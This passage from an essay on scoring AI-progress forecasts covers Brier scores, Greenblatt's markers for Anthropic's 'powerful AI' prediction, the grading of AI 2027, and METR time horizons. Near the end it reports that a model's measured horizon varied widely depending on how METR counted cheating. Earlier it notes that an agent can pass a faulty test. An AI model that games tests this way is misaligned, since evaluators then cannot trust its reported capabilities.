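| Expected rates | 60% and 45%, with her reasons | The likelihood ratio |
| Dependence adjustment | 20 tasks count as five, with her reasons | The final forecast |
| Dated changes | Each edit, its reason, and the forecast before and after | Whether the edits all favour one conclusion |

The dated changes matter because small edits can have large effects. Suppose she decides after the test that one of the eight failed tasks was unfair and removes it. If the remaining tasks are independent, 12 successes out of 19 give a likelihood ratio of 3.4 and a forecast of 46%, up from 38%. Even if that task was unfair, she should inspect all 20 by the same rule, because if she inspects only the failures, she will never remove a success that the agent got through a faulty test.

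### What she still has to judge

An auditor with this record can recompute the 24%, but can't prove that 60% and 45% were the right rates to expect. If she had set the slow-progress rate at 40%, the forecast that treats all the tasks as independent would rise from 38% to 56%, and at 50% it would fall to 27%. Counting the tasks as only five independent ones narrows the range to between 22% and 27%, so adjusting for dependence also makes the forecast depend less on her other guesses.

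She could improve those guesses by running older agents on the same tasks. If last year's agent completed 40% and this year's completes 45%, she has some idea of what slow progress looks like. She could also use IDEA to collect expected rates from several colleagues, then weight their answers by Cooke's method, using questions about the older agents' results as the test questions.

She would still have to choose a starting probability (the 20%) and decide whether her tasks represent the month-long projects in her forecast and whether two hypotheses are enough to describe the future. Two careful people could keep perfect records of the same test and still publish different forecasts, but a reader could see which entries they disagreed about.

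### Time and secrecy

Suppose she spends half an hour specifying each task and writing its test, and another 15 minutes checking the result. The exercise takes 15 hours, for a change from 20% to 24%. Most users won't do this for every new model, and it would be a poor use of time for someone who only wants to know whether to buy a subscription. It makes more sense for people whose forecasts influence others. The second test takes less time because she can reuse the tasks.

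Structured elicitation also takes effort and money. Hanea and Nane describe Cooke's method as "fairly demanding", and Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) notes that many conservation projects can't pay for face-to-face meetings or a trained facilitator. AI companies can afford both, and although their employees' time is expensive, Anthropic had already asked 18 of its staff to spend more than two hours each trying Opus 4.5.

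It is harder to decide whether to keep the tasks secret. The engineer's tasks may contain her employer's code, and if she publishes them, AI companies may train later models on them, so the tasks will no longer measure the same thing. If she keeps them private, outsiders have to trust her. It also matters who else has seen them. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned of this only when OpenAI announced a model's results.

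A forecaster who needs to keep her record confidential can publish a cryptographic hash of it before the test. The hash is a short code that anyone with the file can recompute, but it doesn't reveal the file's contents. She can later show the file to an auditor who has agreed not to share it, and if the code matches, the auditor knows she hasn't changed the file since publishing the hash. The hash doesn't stop her from preparing several different records and showing only the one that turned out well. To rule that out, she would have to number her tests and report every result.

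## Grading forecasts once results are in

The engineer's record lets a stranger check how she reached her forecast. Once the forecast's date has passed, anyone can also check how accurate it was. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome that earlier sections used without naming it:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

As before, the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average of her scores over many questions. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible.

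Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and Carla forecasts 30% while Dan forecasts 5%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, Carla scores 0.09 and Dan 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen. If it does, she scores 0.49 and he scores 0.90. Over many such events, Carla would average 0.21 and Dan 0.27, so people get the best average score by stating the probability they really believe. But on a single event, Dan beats her 70% of the time. After 20 independent events, Carla would be ahead about 89% of the time.

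AI forecasters rarely get 20 independent results. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that even on ForecastBench, a large test of how well AI models forecast, only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons.

### Making Anthropic's prediction testable

In a March 2025 post about its advice to the White House, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The advice itself said only that such systems "could emerge" that soon. In November 2025, Greenblatt tried to turn this into a forecast that people could score, assuming that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%.

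Dario Amodei had described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt inferred that it could do three things:

- run AI R&D with almost no human help, at least as fast as people would
- do almost all the remote scientific work of any one company, in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

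He would call the prediction clearly false if AIs obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He thought AI R&D would be the easiest to judge, at least for employees of AI companies. Outsiders might have to wait longer if a company didn't release its best model.

Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6%. If it doesn't arrive by then, his Brier score will be 0.0036, where lower is better, and a forecaster who said 50% will score 0.25. If it does, he will score 0.88. Non-arrival is only about 1.9 times as likely under his forecast as under the 50% one (0.94 / 0.50), and he warned readers not to conclude too much from one miss.

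A reader of the Redwood Research post on LessWrong checked the 6% with Laplace's rule of succession. If a pattern has held for n years, the rule gives a chance of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that it will hold for another year. METR's trend had held for six years, so its chance of holding for two more was 7/8 × 8/9, or 78%. That leaves a 22% chance of a break, and an 11% chance of faster progress if half of all breaks are upwards. Powerful AI by early 2027 would need a very large upward break, so 6% seems reasonable. The calculation is rough, though, because the earliest points on the trend are doubtful.

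### Markers along the way

Greenblatt didn't want to wait until July 2027, so he worked out what should happen before then if Anthropic was right. He compressed the *AI 2027* scenario's timeline to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027.

| Date | Speed of research engineers with AI | Company engineering tasks that AIs usually complete |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | 1.5 hours |
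| March 2026 | 1.8x | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Many months |
| December 2026 | AIs fully automate research engineering | Practically all |

An increase from one day to two weeks between March and June is 3.3 doublings, or more than one a month. Greenblatt expected one every 5.5 months. He thought December 2026 would look roughly like the March marker, with engineers working 1.75 times as fast.

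He also said beforehand how he would update his forecasts. If events matched the markers through June, he would raise his 6% to about 15%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.8. If progress fell between his own forecast and the markers, he would shorten his timelines, and he thought Anthropic should then lengthen its own.

Anthropic published no markers, so these are his reconstruction. If one isn't met, Anthropic can reply that it expected a different path, such as slow progress followed by a breakthrough.

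By late 2026, the evidence was mixed. OpenAI's records suggest that progress was well behind the markers. Its agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, but the March marker required success on most day-long engineering tasks. Greenblatt's example for June was writing production-ready inference software for a new chip, and OpenAI's agents succeeded only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving stacks.

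Estimates of uplift were closer to the markers. Greenblatt's estimate for the start of April was 1.6x, a little below the 1.8x marker. In August, he privately estimated 1.7x for all AI R&D labour, nearly the level he had forecast for December. Kokotajlo's August estimate for coding was 2x, still well below the June marker, but Anthropic's staff had reported 4x in the spring, which would have exceeded it.

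METR's November report suggests even faster progress. The AI Futures Project took it to mean that AI alone was multiplying Anthropic's pace by 1.7. Greenblatt had written that making engineers 10 times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, and had put a 15% chance on a speed-up of more than 10x by the end of 2026. By his conversion, Anthropic would already have passed the September marker. But METR's range started at 1.3x, and AI may have helped with much more than engineering.

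Progress was probably faster than Greenblatt expected but slower than the pace his markers described. Nothing suggests that AIs had fully automated research engineering by December, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters still expected full automation of AI research in 2027. Greenblatt's prediction remains open until July.

In March 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt doubts that Anthropic will admit when such predictions are wrong, which worries him more than the overly aggressive predictions themselves. The share of code written by AI was also a poor thing to predict because it doesn't show how much faster people work. Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of only 20% to 40% when Claude was probably already writing most of their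 code.

### How fast reality followed AI 2027

*AI 2027* gave no probabilities for its events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says vague statements are more likely to be true, but the team wanted specific hypotheses even when each one was unlikely. The team therefore graded the scenario by its pace, with 100% meaning that events were on schedule.

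The first grades appeared in early 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Overall, reality was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised this to between 70% and 90%. It converts a pace into a date for an Automated Coder like this:

date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

The scenario came out in April 2025 (2025.25), and the formula puts the milestone at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 75% of the predicted pace, reaching the milestone would take 2.33 years.

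| Pace | Date |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2028.17, early 2028 |
| 65% | 2027.94, late 2027 |
| 75% | 2027.58, mid-2027 |
| 90% | 2027.19, early 2027 |

The formula assumes a constant pace. In the first grading, the authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and allowing for this moved the start of the scenario's rapid takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028. The pace may also have risen between the two gradings. At the first grading's pace of 65%, reality had covered about 6 months of the scenario by the end of 2025, and at the second grading's 75%, it had covered about 12 months by August 2026. This implies that it covered 6 months of the scenario in 7 months, a pace of nearly 90%. But the two gradings used different metrics, so some of this increase may not be real.

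### Choosing what to grade

The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors preferred the category average because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative about how close AI is to automating research. That reason is sensible, and their choice gave their scenario a lower score.

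A forecast can also get two grades on the same metric, depending on which version of the prediction is used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace predicted by a typical run of the original model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but at 66% of the pace in the misdrawn graph that the authors had shared. The graph seems the fairer test of what they published, since the public saw it, but the model's run is better for judging what they believed.

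In the uplift grade, an error about the starting level can look like slow growth. An author explained in a Second Thoughts discussion that the score was low, at 17%, mostly because the team had changed its mind about the level of uplift, not about how fast it was growing. When the team wrote the scenario, METR hadn't yet published its first developer trial. Suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 1.2x to 1.4x in a year, but it really rises from 1.0x to 1.2x. The increase is the same, but actual uplift has only just reached the scenario's starting point, so the grade counts the pace as zero.

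The August grade leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. One of the benchmark predictions was a clear miss. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Removing that miss raises the grade, while removing the computing predictions, which were mostly on pace, probably lowers it. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but less sense for judging the forecasters, because their early mistakes are part of their record.

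The authors also graded their own qualitative predictions, which gave them more freedom in grading. They gave themselves credit for a passage about training models to follow written rules, but admitted that it was already true when they published it. They had expected the leading company to be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals and conceded that the lead looked more like 0 to 2 months. In August, they reported that China had not consolidated its AI projects in the way the scenario described. Their biggest error was about public concern, and they wondered whether they should have picked a different survey to measure it. They may be right, but forecasters are more likely to doubt a measure after a miss than after a success.

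They publish their spreadsheet, so outsiders can regrade the scenario with other metrics. Someone with no stake in the result could also choose the metrics for 2027 now, before anyone knows which ones will make the scenario look accurate.

### Experts who expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts and superforecasters for predictions through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round from late 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, more than twice the median forecast.

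GPT-5.2 solved five problems, while the median forecast was equivalent to about two. This is a large error, but a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 with the outcomes of 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters underestimated them the most, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

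People who already expected fast progress made more accurate forecasts of benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
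| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. Even if they had started from the correct figure, revenue tripling every year would have reached only about $19 billion. Respondents with shorter timelines were no more accurate than those with longer ones, so the results don't show which group is right about the next decade.

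The survey's median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, for an average of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category.

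Questions that are easy to grade may also favour AI. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions its author made in January. She gave five tasks an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year and five harder ones a 20% chance. By mid-August, AIs had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad was easy to score because it has official marks. She asked two AI models to help score the rest, and they disagreed about whether an agent had ever organised a child's birthday party.

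She concluded that AIs were reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. However, she didn't raise her probability of extreme outcomes to match, partly because tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. Similarly, experts on the panel who underestimate benchmark scores may still be right about when AI will be able to run a company's research.

Some of the panel's questions are hard to interpret. One asked what share of panellists would later say that each scenario of AI progress had come closest to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally treated the answers as probabilities, but someone who expects 30% of panellists to choose the fastest scenario isn't giving that scenario a 30% chance of happening. The institute corrected the error after criticism.

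### One model with three time horizons

A forecast with a clear date and a named measure can still be impossible to score if the measure gives several results. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

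Greenblatt had suggested halving METR's horizons to estimate how long a task AIs could do inside a company. His own forecast for June 2026 comes to about 4 hours, if the 1.5 hours of October 2025 doubled every 5.5 months. Applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, his rule gives three verdicts:

| METR's figure | Halved | Compared with Greenblatt's forecast and markers for June |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 5.7 hours | Slightly ahead of his forecast |
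| 71 hours | 35.5 hours | About nine times his forecast, but short of the two-week marker |
| Over 270 hours | Over 135 hours | Past the two-week marker |

The same test of a model could show either that Greenblatt's forecast was nearly right or that AI was ahead of even the markers he thought it very unlikely to meet. He foresaw part of this problem when he warned that METR's tasks might be too easy to be meaningful by the end of 2026. Forecasters can't anticipate every dispute, but they can state in advance how they will count cheating and which measure they will use if METR calls its own figure unreliable.

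### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, but in 2026 it went slower because OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed some training. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

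A two-week pause at one company hardly matters to a date in 2030, so it shouldn't prevent anyone from scoring the forecasts, even though the condition has already failed if read literally. But the forecasters haven't said how long a pause would have to be to matter. After a miss, they will have a reason to call a given pause important, and their critics will have a reason to dismiss it.

Forecasters can also be tempted to count only the successes among forecasts whose assumptions failed. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 50% chance each, assuming no slowdown. Six are unaffected by a slowdown, and three of those happen. Slowdowns affect the other four, and two of those happen anyway. If she leaves out all four, her record is three out of six, which matches her 50% forecast. If she leaves out the two failures but counts the two successes because they happened despite the slowdown, her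 record becomes five out of eight.

Leaving out all the affected forecasts can mislead too. Companies are more likely to pause when their models become dangerous, which tends to be when progress is fast. The forecasts that remain would then come mostly from periods of slower progress, and a good forecaster could look too aggressive.

If a forecast assumes no slowdown in AI development and one happens, the forecaster can move the deadline by a rule fixed in advance, such as one day for every day that the leading company isn't training its most capable models. This is crude because researchers keep working during a pause. The forecaster can also publish an unconditional forecast. Suppose she gives an Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Her unconditional forecast is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.10,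 or 38%, and readers can score it whatever the companies do. The AI Futures Project considers the conditional forecast more informative, and it is more useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down. Publishing both would take only two more estimates, the chance of a slowdown and the chance of an Automated Coder if one happens, and readers could score the first of these too.
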